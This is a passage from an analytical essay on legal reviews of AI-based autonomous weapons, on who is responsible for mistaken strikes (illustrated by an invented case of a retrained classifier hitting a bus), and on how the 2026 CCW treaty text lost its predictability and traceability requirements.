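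Those hopes have not been fulfilled for weapons. At the symposium in May 2025, many of the scientists and engineers acknowledged that they did not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons would arrive at lethal decisions, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*. Explanations can also suggest what to test, but in principle they cannot replace testing. If a tool highlights the turret in a picture of a tank, this suggests that the classifier relies on turrets, but it might be relying on the turret's shadow or on something the highlighting does not capture. To find out, testers have to cover the turret and see whether the score for "tank" falls, then put something turret-shaped on a bus and see whether it rises. Even then, an explanation of one picture may not hold for the next. If a weapon checked its own explanations before firing, testers would have to test the software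 that did the checking too.

So a reviewer should use these tools to find faults. If a tool shows a classifier responding to churned mud, the reviewer has a strong reason to withhold approval, but a result showing only sensible features is weak evidence in the weapon's favour.

### When a changed model becomes a new weapon

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. States that conduct reviews generally count a significantly modified weapon as new, but their tests differ. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and the army's national security lawyers have to issue another. Buchan asks whether the change is *material*. Modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it attacks the enemy's would be material,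 but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not.

These tests are hard to apply to retraining. An update that teaches a munition to recognise tanks with tyres on them does not change the munition's purpose, warhead or range, and engineers might describe it as restoring a capability. But the updated munition may also start to flag lorries that carry tyres. McKee and Colclough say the army should define when retraining an approved system requires a new review. The best test is probably whether the update could change which civilian objects the weapon strikes. The number of altered parameters is a poor guide, because a small alteration may have large effects.

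A weapon that keeps learning in service is even harder to review, because it changes without anyone submitting the changes for approval. Read literally, Article 36 requires review before the weapon enters service, so reviewers would have to foresee everything it might encounter, what it would learn each time, and whether its resulting behaviour would be lawful. They could do that only if the weapon's learning were very tightly restricted.

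Many lawyers therefore favour further reviews after deployment. A review that covers only what the weapon has already learned comes too late, because the weapon may have struck people while behaving in a way that nobody had approved. Repeated reviews can be consistent with Article 36 if reviewers approve both the weapon's present behaviour and anything it might reasonably learn before the next review. If that review is due in 30 days, the designers must restrict the learning so that 30 days of combat cannot take the weapon's behaviour outside what the reviewers approved.

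Under this approach, some learning would need no new review. For example, a weapon designed to locate and shoot a moving target might learn to aim further ahead of a fast vehicle. This improves how it pursues a fixed goal, and is acceptable as long as it does not increase the risk of unlawful strikes. But if the weapon could improve its hit rate by firing when civilians are closer than the original review assumed, its designers would have to prevent it from learning to do so, or stop and ask for a new review. Any change that raises the danger to civilians, or creates a new kind of danger, requires a lawyer to reconsider whether the attacker is taking all feasible precautions.

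This is a good legal answer, but it depends on somebody being able to tell that the danger has not increased, which usually takes trials. If 500 munitions each learn from their own flights, they become 500 different systems, and showing that each has a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 1.5 million trials. It is also unclear how reviewers would reach the munitions during a battle. Designers could have each weapon report when it had changed enough to need a review, but jamming might block the report, and the component that detects such a change would itself need testing. Lundgren and Wood understandably doubt that weapons of this kind could ever pass.

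### Freezing, reviewing updates, or approving a range

The simplest solution is to freeze the model. The formula's first assumption then holds as long as nobody changes the software, but the second still becomes less reliable as the battlefield changes.

A frozen munition can become much more dangerous to civilians without any change to the munition itself, and checking only for modifications would miss this. Buchan's view that states need not review AI weapons continuously therefore seems too relaxed, although he is right that Article 36 does not require it when there has been no material change. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service, which would make someone responsible for noticing the increased danger. Britain's rule might also cover the case, if moving to a different battlefield counts as a change of use.

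If the army does update the model, it need not always repeat every trial. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same pictures of civilian vehicles and look for any that the new version would strike and the old one would not. The reasoning is the same as for simulation:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of new wrong strikes

If engineers compare the updated software with the previous version on 29,956 independent pictures and find no new errors, they can be 95% confident that the update has raised the failure rate by less than one in 10,000. The pictures have to be ones that the engineers did not use in preparing the update, and they should include things that the updated weapon is likely to mistake for targets, such as lorries full of tyres. Any weakness in the original trials also affects this test, but a computer can make the comparison in minutes, which is fast enough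 for a war in which the enemy changes its disguises every few weeks.

The lawyers would have to work as fast. McKee and Colclough think the army's central office would become a bottleneck. They propose, among other things, that it review a base system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war review the modifications. This division suits the comparison of versions, because the warhead, range and geofence stay the same while the classifier changes. But people near the front may have neither the technical knowledge to judge an update nor access to anyone who has it, a problem Buchan raises about reviews by commanders. A standard comparison, which engineers at home would run and send with the update, would reduce this problem.

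The remaining option is to approve a range of change in advance and let the weapon learn within it. Limiting how far each parameter may move is not a reliable way to define that range, because small changes can add up. If one unit in a network multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by its own parameter and adds the results, and each pixel value can be as high as 1, then moving every parameter by 0.001 can shift the total by 10. A network has many such units in successive layers, so reviewers would need a proof covering every permitted combination of parameter changes, which is not feasible for a large image classifier.

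Limiting what a weapon's learning can affect after approval is much easier. If the classifier is frozen and the weapon can only raise the score a target needs before it strikes, any target that passes the new threshold would also have passed the old one. The weapon therefore cannot strike a vehicle that the approved version would have spared in the same encounter, and reviewers can accept this without new trials. However, the weapon may learn to ignore real tanks, and an enemy who understood the rule could try to teach it to do so. Learning confined to navigation or fuel use, within a fixed geofence and the same time limit, also leaves the classifier unchanged, but it may lead the weapon over roads with more civilian traffic.

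Testers can now produce adequate evidence for only one of these arrangements for target recognition, a frozen model with reviewed updates. If munitions were to learn new targets in flight, reviewers would have to approve a classifier that did not yet exist.

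## Who is responsible for a strike nobody foresaw

A weapon can kill people by mistake even when its model is frozen and its updates are reviewed, and it may be hard to say whose mistake it was. In an invented case that begins like the symposium's scenario, the enemy hangs tyres on its tanks, and the image classifier in an army's loitering munition stops recognising them. The manufacturer's engineers retrain the classifier in two days with 400 pictures of tyre-covered tanks. The army's testers run the old and new versions on 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, none of them carrying tyres, and find no vehicle that only the new version would strike. The army's lawyers approve the update.

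Three days later a commander launches one of the munitions over a road where scouts have counted eight tanks and no civilian traffic. A bus with spare tyres roped to its roof then turns onto the road. The new classifier identifies the bus as a tank, and the munition dives. An operator watching the video has three seconds to stop it but doesn't, and twenty-two passengers die.

A soldier who deliberately fired on the bus would be a war criminal, but nobody in this case meant to kill the passengers or expected them to die. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap, meaning that it would be unfair to hold any human responsible for the harm, even though someone would have been responsible if a person had done the same thing.

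### Matthias and Sparrow

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) introduced the term in a discussion of lifts, robot pets and cancer diagnosis. The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. Having control requires knowing how the machine will behave.
3. Nobody can know how a machine will behave if it keeps learning while in use.
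4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of what such a machine does.

Control normally passes from the manufacturer to the user through the operating manual, which describes what to expect. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this arrangement does not work for a lift that learns from the traffic in its building. Such a lift might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since delivery.

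The third step introduces unpredictability, which arises because a system keeps learning while in use. The munition that hit the bus did not learn in flight. Engineers chose its new training pictures, and testers examined the version later used in the strike. Matthias would reply that a neural network is a black box even when its parameters are fixed, and that only testing can show what it has learned. That is true, but a single test picture of a lorry loaded with tyres might have revealed the fault.

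Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not answer the question of responsibility, because it does not rule out an error in a particular lift. This seems wrong, because a chemist who sells a drug that he knows will harm one patient in 50, and warns nobody, is responsible for the harm even though he does not know which patients will suffer it. Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without publicising their dangers.

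Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons:

1. A way of fighting is unethical if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible for its war crimes. They may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong target, and a machine that learns may do things they could neither predict nor control.
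3. The commander is not responsible, because his orders do not determine what a machine does if it chooses its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.
5. Using such weapons is therefore unethical.

In Sparrow's argument, only the premise about programmers depends on unpredictability. He does not think unpredictability alone excuses the commander. If it were the only problem, he writes, using an autonomous weapon would be "like using long-range artillery", and an officer who accepted the risk of a stray shell would be responsible when it killed someone. He excuses the commander only when the machine makes a real choice of its own. His example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps in revenge for the destruction of other robots. He compares such a machine to a child soldier, who is not fully under his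 commander's control but is too young to be held responsible.

Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" attack someone else "must remain somewhat mysterious". Other philosophers reject the argument, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Even if Sparrow is right about his aircraft, the munition that hit the bus was very different, because it only compared a score with a threshold. Sparrow himself classes the autonomous weapons of his day with other long-range weapons that may go astray.

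Matthias's argument depends on a machine that keeps learning, and Sparrow's on one that has reasons of its own, so neither fits the bus case well. The difficulty there is more ordinary, because several people each did a small part of what went wrong.

### What each person knew and controlled

| | Knew | Could have found out | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That all 400 new pictures showed tanks with tyres | Whether tyres alone raised the score | The training pictures |
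| Tester | That the update made no new errors on 3,000 pictures | How it scored civilian vehicles with tyres | Which pictures to test |
| Commander | The scouts' count and the test summary | What the update had changed, and whether buses used the road | Whether, where and when to launch |
| Operator | What the video showed | Very little in three seconds | The abort button |
| State | Whatever its officials knew | Everything above | Deadlines, budgets and the rules for approving updates |

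The developer was closest to the cause. Showing a classifier 400 tanks carrying tyres, and no lorries carrying them, may teach it to treat tyres as a sign of a tank, and an experienced engineer ought to recognise that danger. Fifty pictures of farm lorries carrying tyres, labelled as civilian, might have prevented the strike. If the developer told the army that nobody had tested the update on such vehicles, much of the responsibility would pass to the people who used it anyway. Matthias and Sparrow would agree, since they think a user who knows a machine's limits takes on responsibility by using it.

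With no new errors in 3,000 pictures, the tester could be 95% confident that the update added fewer than one error per 1,000 vehicles, but only for vehicles like those in the pictures. Tyres were the reason for the update, so he should have thought to test it on civilian vehicles carrying tyres. If his superiors gave him only one day to test it, they deserve a good part of the blame.

A commander cannot examine a classifier, but he can ask what an update has changed. An officer who knew the district and learned that the update concerned tyres might have thought of the buses. He could also have kept his scouts watching the road until the munition struck.

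The operator may well be the first to get the blame, despite having had the least control. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025), a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, cites aviation studies in which pilots remained responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She warns that courts may hold users of AI weapons responsible in the same way. She would rather treat errors involving these weapons as failures of a whole system of people and machines.

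Someone who knew both what was in the training pictures and what local buses carry on their roofs could have foreseen the strike on the bus. Nobody did, because no one person knew both.

### Intent

Criminal law applies to individuals, and for the most serious crimes their guilt depends partly on their state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, a person is criminally responsible only if they act with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard.

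According to Greipl's *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (2023), someone intends a result under Article 30 if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have disagreed about the second kind of intent. In Thomas Lubanga's case in 2007, they held that a suspect only had to know of a risk and accept it. They rejected this in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case in 2009 and required near certainty, and the court has followed the stricter view since. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court reaffirmed that view in Germain Katanga's case, where it declined to base criminal liability on foreseeing and accepting a risk.

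The commander who launched the munition that hit the bus meant to destroy tanks and had no reason to think a bus was there. He did not intend to attack civilians in either sense, and neither did the developer, the tester or the operator.

Someone who wants to kill civilians does not escape responsibility by using an unpredictable weapon. If the commander had known about the tyres and launched the munition in the hope of hitting a bus, he would have meant to cause the deaths. Greipl reports that most scholars would consider that intent sufficient even if he believed the weapon would probably miss. A minority read Article 30 as also requiring him to know that the deaths would follow. On that reading, a murderer could help his defence by choosing an unreliable weapon, which is a good reason to prefer the majority's reading.

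A commander can also be nearly certain that a weapon will strike civilians without knowing which ones. The earlier weapon that searched for rocket launchers wrongly struck 2% of the trucks it encountered. If its errors are independent and it searches a road with 490 trucks, the chance that it strikes none of them is 0.98⁴⁹⁰, or about one in 20,000. A commander who knew those figures and launched anyway could hardly claim that he had only accepted a risk.

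But an army can divide the same danger among many commanders so that none of them is certain of causing harm. Suppose 500 commanders each launch one munition with a 1% chance of hitting a bus. The chance that at least one bus is hit is more than 99%, but only the general who ordered all 500 launches could have been nearly certain of that. The general would still be hard to convict, because any general who plans a long bombing campaign also knows that some civilians will die, and the law does not treat every such campaign as an attack on civilians.

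### Recklessness

*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) discusses a very similar case, in which a weapon programmed to hit tanks attacks a bus full of civilians. It identifies three gaps in which criminal law may fail to hold anyone responsible.

One possible basis for responsibility is risk-taking. A reckless person sees a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason. Civil-law countries have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees possible harm and accepts it. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and lawyers have interpreted that word to include recklessness. The Rome Statute excludes recklessness. Bo says opinions differ on whether it covers *dolus eventualis*, although the ICC's own decisions now suggest that it does not.

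The verdict can therefore depend as much on the court as on the facts. In a variant of the bus case, the tester notices that the new version gives a high score to a tractor loaded with tyres and reports this. The commander reads the report, knows that people in the area carry tyres on their vehicles, and launches anyway because he wants to destroy the tanks. He is reckless, and a national court that applied the protocol's standard might convict him. The ICC probably would not, because he was never close to certain that the munition would strike a civilian vehicle.

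In the original case the commander has read no such report, so he is not liable even under the lower standard. Recklessness requires a person to be aware of the risk, so it cannot cover an unforeseen strike. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo came to a similar conclusion about people who work with partly autonomous weapons and AI targeting tools. She thought a standard that included risk-taking would deal better with someone who knowingly accepts the danger of killing civilians, but that in most cases the user would not meet even that standard, because autonomy changes what the people involved can perceive.

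Knowing in general that classifiers make mistakes is not enough to make a commander reckless for using one. Every gunner knows that shells stray, and firing artillery is not reckless for that reason alone. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander knew of a risk too large to justify, and that would depend on what was in the test summary.

Bo also notes that neither treaty makes indiscriminate attack a separate war crime, although she thinks the duty to distinguish is the rule that autonomous weapons are most likely to break. International courts have dealt with this gap by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in the cases of Tihomir Blaškić and Stanislav Galić, and the ICC in that of Bosco Ntaganda. The crime of attacking civilians fits indiscriminate attacks poorly because it consists of aiming at civilians,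 while an indiscriminate attacker fails to aim properly.

### The operator who does nothing

The remaining problem Bo raises concerns people who fail to stop a weapon. The treaties describe war crimes as actions, such as "directing" or "launching" an attack, but the operator on the day of the strike did nothing. He may have neglected his duty to suspend an unlawful attack, but neither treaty makes it a crime to fail to take precautions.

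Most countries' criminal law treats a failure to act as equal to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute is less clear, because its drafters deleted a provision on omissions and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. The two treaties also define the crime of attacking civilians differently. The protocol requires death or serious injury, so a court can ask whether the operator's inaction led to it, while under the Rome Statute the crime is complete as soon as someone directs the attack.

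A person can be guilty of an omission only if he was able to act. The operator probably could not have acted if he had only three seconds to recognise a bus from above and press a button. His legal position would be much worse if he had 20 seconds, saw passengers at the windows and let the munition continue. An army that says humans supervise its weapons should therefore find out how long an operator needs to recognise a mistake, since otherwise it may have put him there mainly to take the blame.

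### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute looks more promising because it can apply to commanders who did not know about the crimes. It makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or *should have known* about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. If a munition counted as one of the commander's forces, a prosecutor could argue that he should have known about the tyres.

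Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, shows that command responsibility does not extend to autonomous weapons because it applies to relations between people. The signs of effective control that ICC judges listed in the Bemba case include the power to promote, discipline or investigate members of a force, and nobody can do those things to a munition. Some lawyers reply that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon or restrict its area, much as he can with troops, but Spadaro answers that a commander can do that with any weapon.

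The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, including its mental element. A classifier has no intentions, so it cannot commit one. Treating the operator as the subordinate does not meet the requirement either, because the operator did not intend to attack civilians. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander is not liable under Article 28.

Article 28 still applies to the people involved in using the weapon. Suppose the operator had deliberately let three earlier munitions hit civilian cars, and the commander would have learned this if he had read his unit's reports. If the operator then deliberately let another munition hit the bus, and a court accepted that a deliberate failure to act can be a war crime, the commander could be responsible for that crime. Spadaro also thinks the doctrine is still useful because it states what superiors must do to prevent crimes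 when their forces use autonomous weapons.

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, is more confident in existing law, and argues that command and state responsibility are enough as long as commanders have predictability, training and discipline. The commander in the bus case lacked predictability. West's argument is more persuasive if command responsibility includes military discipline as well as criminal law, since an army can remove an officer for poor judgment without proving intent. It could also remove the officer who gave the tester one day. But a demotion may seem a small response to 22 deaths, and the army decides whether to impose it.

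### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, sets out two conditions: the conduct must break a rule of international law that binds the state, and it must be attributable to the state. What soldiers do in war is attributable to the state they serve. Nobody has to show that a particular soldier meant to do wrong, because the claim is against the state and is not a criminal charge.

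In a claim against the state, the families in the bus case would not have to choose between blaming the tester and blaming the commander. They could point to the army's failure to find out what else might trigger the new version, or to a legal review that approved it without evidence about tyres. Yang says a state can be responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon without adequate testing or review. The officials who approved the work of the manufacturer's engineers were acting for the state, even if the engineers were not.

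A state is still responsible only if it breached an obligation. The duty to verify a target requires only what is feasible, so a mistaken strike does not by itself prove a breach. If the army had tested the classifier on vehicles with tyres and it had failed only because of an odd reflection from the bus's windscreen, there might be no breach, and the state would owe the families nothing under these rules. Even if there were a breach, claims are usually made by one government against another, so the families would depend on their own government to bring one, perhaps years later and in negotiations over many other things.

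A state can pay for the harm from a strike without holding any individual responsible. If a tester's superiors cut testing time to look efficient, the state may pay for the resulting harm while those superiors keep their jobs.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has a proposal for the first of these problems. Her *War Torts* (2022), whose opening Bo quotes, describes the law of armed conflict as having "a built-in accountability gap". A tort is a civil wrong for which the person harmed can claim compensation. Under Crootof's scheme, states would have to pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. The bus passengers' families would need to show that the army's munition killed their relatives, but not that anyone was careless.

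War torts would help in the case the other rules do not cover, the reflection in the windscreen. They would also give the army a financial reason to look for faults, since it would pay for the ones it failed to find. But a rich state might come to treat the payments as the price of using a bad classifier, so war torts should not replace the duty to test it. The hardest part would be getting states to agree, because those that expect to do most of the bombing would pay most of the claims. Somebody would also have to hear claims by civilians against a government at war with their country.

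### Replies to Sparrow

Many philosophers reply to Sparrow that a person can be responsible for a particular strike without foreseeing it. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. A commander controls whether a munition is over the road, even though he does not control when it selects the bus. If he knows it is unpredictable and sends it anyway, he is to blame for that decision.

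This is convincing when the decision to launch was bad. If the commander knew that nobody had tested the update on civilian vehicles with unusual loads, and launched near a town to save an hour, we can blame him for the passengers' deaths even though he could not foresee the bus. It does not help when the risk was reasonable. Suppose the tests were thorough, the road was empty at dawn and the eight tanks were about to shell a hospital. Launching was then right, and it would be odd to blame him for it because a bus later appeared.

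In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility over the chain of command. That suits the bus case better than looking for one culprit, because the person who set the testing deadline shares responsibility with the person who launched the weapon. But each share may become too small to matter. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of ordinary air strikes, in which the analyst thinks the commander pressed him, the commander thinks the analyst misinformed him, and both conclude that they are not to blame. To spread responsibility without losing it, an army has to write down beforehand who must check what.

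A different reply is that a person of high standing can agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, which Champagne and Tonkens call "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A defence minister might sign such an undertaking for the munition and, after the strike, apologise to the families, explain what happened and resign. He couldn't complain of unfairness, as an unlucky lieutenant could, because he knew the terms. He would also have had a strong reason to ask about testing before he signed.

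However, the minister cannot make himself guilty of a war crime by signing, just as a father cannot take on the guilt for his son's burglary. Criminal guilt depends on what a person did and intended. The minister can accept in advance the duties to explain, compensate and resign. Sparrow writes that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. Nobody chose to kill the people on that bus, so the minister could tell their relatives why the army used the weapon but could not give anyone's reasons for killing them.

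The most common legal reply is that many accidents in war already have no culprit. Kevin Jon Heller, whose 2023 article Bo answers, gives the example of a reliable guided missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it committed no crime if he had no reason to suspect a fault. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank also commits no crime. Heller thinks autonomous weapons would create a problem only if they caused more harm for which no one is accountable than human soldiers do, and he expects the weapons to make fewer mistakes.

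Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. Whether a munition fits that description depends on how often its mistakes are nobody's fault, and one case like the bus cannot show that. But Heller's comparison also needs statistics on soldiers' errors, which Bo points out are lacking. She adds that the present lack of accountability is not inevitable. It comes partly from rules aimed at deliberate harm, and partly from governments that have little interest in investigating mistakes.

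Heller is right about the first bus, at least if the army tested the update properly. If the law excuses a soldier's honest mistake about a vehicle, there is no good reason to punish an equally honest mistake about a classifier. But the classifier's error can recur in a way that a soldier's may not, because hundreds of other munitions carry the version that hit the bus. Whether the next strike also counts as an accident depends on whether anyone finds out why the first one happened.

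### What logs and explanations can add

Suppose the munition transmitted its last camera frame before impact, and the army kept both versions of the classifier. Investigators run the frame through the new version, which scores it 0.96 for "tank", above the strike threshold of 0.9. The old version scores the same frame 0.08, so without the update the munition would not have struck the bus. When the investigators paint the tyres out of the frame, the new version's score drops to 0.11. In the training files they find 400 tanks with tyres and no civilian vehicles with tyres.

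Bo warns that a black box may make it impossible to test what caused a strike. With a frozen model and a saved frame, investigators can at least establish whether the update made the difference, without reading the network's parameters. The problem is much more serious for a weapon that learns in flight, because the version that fired is destroyed with the munition. Jamming could cause a similar problem for a frozen weapon, leaving investigators with the right software but no frame to test it on.

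Records of what people knew are more important for assigning blame than the classifier's score, which cannot establish whether a commander was reckless. If a tester asked for two more days to photograph lorries carrying tyres and a colonel refused, a record of that exchange might help a prosecutor judge whether the colonel was reckless. It would also be evidence that someone had foreseen the danger. Armies should therefore keep the warnings that accompany a software update, and the names of those who received them, along with the software itself.

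*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the group Article 36, proposes a legal requirement of "explicability", meaning that people must be able to understand how a weapon system works. The rule would prohibit weapons that function in certain opaque ways. It would also give weapons reviewers something definite to examine and help courts judge how people used the weapons that remained lawful. The group takes the idea from civilian law and policy, where organisations that use automated data processing may have to build explicable systems and give explanations to people harmed by them. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as part of the human control that accountability requires.

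The rule's effect depends on what counts as an explanation. The investigators found one by experiment: the new version responds to tyres. If that is enough, an image classifier could satisfy the rule, which would mainly require armies to run such experiments before a strike as well as after it. If people must be able to follow how the network reaches its result internally, the rule would probably prohibit the munition. The less demanding reading would still help with accountability, because a commander who had been told about the tyres could no longer say that he did not know.

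An explanation of a strike does not always identify someone to blame. In the windscreen case, a perfect record might show that the engineers, testers and commander had all been careful. The families would then know for certain that nobody was at fault, which has some value but is not what Sparrow thinks they are owed. They might not learn even that. The Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding text that 54 states had endorsed when West wrote, says the documentation should be open to audit by "relevant defense personnel" but does not mention the people harmed.

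Records affect responsibility most when a second bus is hit. Once the army has found the fault, an officer who launches the same version over a road used by buses with tyres on their roofs knows the risk he is taking. If he sees such a bus under the munition, he may be close to the certainty that the ICC requires. If the army never investigates, he can truthfully say that he knew nothing. The present rules on intent therefore give a government that does not want its officers tried a reason not to investigate, unless another rule requires it to.

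## Whether a treaty should require predictability

A draft text in Geneva at one point required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The traceability requirement would have made it harder for a government to avoid finding out why a munition hit a bus. The final version, which states adopted in September 2026, no longer mentions any of the four, according to Human Rights Watch.

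The text came from the CCW's group of governmental experts, which met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. The group's task was to agree by consensus on elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In den Bosch described the group's work a week after it finished, in a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN produces such transcripts by speech recognition, and they are not official records.

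### How the wording changed

In den Bosch worked from a draft known as the rolling text. In February 2025 the campaign group Article 36 (2025) listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability among the draft's useful elements. In den Bosch issued an updated text on 12 May, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's archive, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

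The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains none of the four terms. It prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, but does not directly specify how predictable the weapon itself must be. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that In den Bosch presented his team's changes to observers in an online consultation on 28 January. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group's March session, Stop Killer Robots urged states to turn the text into a legally binding instrument and asked them to cut a phrase that separated the draft's measures on review and testing from states' legal obligations.

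The four terms reappeared in the draft final report, which the UN's disarmament office dates to 7 July (UNODA, 2026). According to the ICRC, this draft kept the December prohibition and required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

Delegates debated that requirement on 2 September, as recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama defended it. Ukraine called it common sense, since any responsible user wants a weapon to be reliable and predictable. The next day In den Bosch circulated a revision that kept the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed concepts in IHL and said he had added an explanation of them. That afternoon Chile complained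 that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three terms, according to the United Nations.

The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, so it must have dropped the terms in the last day and a half. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but it does not say which states objected to this paragraph. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

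### A rule about results and a rule about the system

The December prohibition depends on whether the people using a weapon can anticipate and limit what an attack will do in a particular place. The July draft added a requirement that the weapon's own functions be predictable and reliable enough, and a weapon can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

The earlier classifier's overall error rate could be anything from 0.8% to 20.8%, because a fifth of the vehicles it meets are unlike those in its tests. On a road with 500 civilian vehicles, a commander should expect between 4 and 104 wrong strikes. With so wide an estimate, he can hardly anticipate the attack's effects, so the rule about results would forbid the launch. In a valley with five civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrong strikes is between 0.04 and about 1. The rule might allow that launch, although he would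 still have to verify targets and take precautions.

If the treaty required the system to be predictable, the army would have to test the classifier more widely or restrict it to a narrower task before issuing it to troops, because nobody can predict how it will classify a fifth of the vehicles it encounters. A landmine on a path that farmers use would satisfy that rule because it is predictable, but it would violate the rule about results.

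In the bus case, the rule about results might not have helped. The commander had a scouts' report of eight tanks and no civilian traffic, and he could argue that he had anticipated the effects as well as anyone could. A rule about the system would have applied days earlier, to the people who retrained the classifier and approved it. They had no evidence about how it treated civilian vehicles carrying tyres, so they would have struggled to claim that its identification of targets was adequately predictable.

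A treaty could also require traceability, which Britain told the group usually means being able to reconstruct a system's history, the data behind it and the logic that led to an output. For this, the investigators of the bus strike needed the last camera frame, both versions of the classifier and the training pictures. An army can keep excellent records of a network that nobody can explain, and those records may reveal the fault. Britain proposed dropping the word "traceability" because it is closely related to explainability, but if a treaty mentioned only explanations, a government might think it had no duty to keep the records.

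The weakness of the rule about the system is the word "adequately". France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted it or "sufficiently" put back, so the chair's wording had apparently dropped it by 2 September. They had good reason, because requiring a weapon simply to be predictable could exclude every autonomous weapon. Australia suggested that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and keep its effects within IHL. This is sensible, but it relies on the rule about results, and a ministry would still not know how many trials to run or which vehicles to include in them.

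The rule about results is also vague. In a UN-recorded session earlier that week, Singapore argued that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested referring to effects that can "reasonably" be anticipated. Both are plausible readings of existing law, but neither establishes whether a range of 4 to 104 is too wide.

### Weapons that change themselves

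Two clauses in the December draft covered changes to a weapon after approval. Under the first, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Under the second, they should review any further development or modification that has a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

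The clause on learning is narrower than it looks. The draft does not define mission parameters, but the preceding clause lists types of target, duration, area and number of engagements as things for users to limit. If those are the parameters, a munition that learned in flight to attack artillery instead of tanks would break the rule. A munition that learned to recognise tanks by their tyres might not, because its assigned target type would still be "tank", even though this change could lead it to attack a bus and kill the people on board. The draft also leaves open whether a human must examine a modification or may just press a button to accept it.

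The clause on review closes much of this gap because it covers target identification directly. It doesn't say that a person must have made the modification, so on a natural reading it would also apply to changes a weapon made to itself. Nobody could review those changes before the next strike, so an army that complied would have to freeze the classifier. The clause would also have covered the tyre update, but the lawyers did review that update, so the clause would have helped only if they had asked for better tests.

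Much of the debate over reviewing modifications was about one adjective. The December draft used "significant". By the final week delegates were arguing over "substantial", and Britain preferred "material" because legal reviewers already use it. In den Bosch adopted "material" in his revision of 3 September.

Neither clause seems to be in the adopted report. After the adoption, France listed legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's changes to its mission parameters among the missing elements. The United States said the group had not had time to agree on when and how to review modifications. But according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey was giving its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters only hours before the adoption. The clause on mission parameters was therefore either removed at the very end or kept in a form too weak for France to count.

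Britain and the US Army already review modified weapons under their own rules and will presumably continue, but states with no such practice have lost a reason to begin. The lost clause on learning during an attack would have supplied a specific rule that no existing treaty contains, on a point where critics and defenders of autonomous weapons largely agree.

### The reasons states gave

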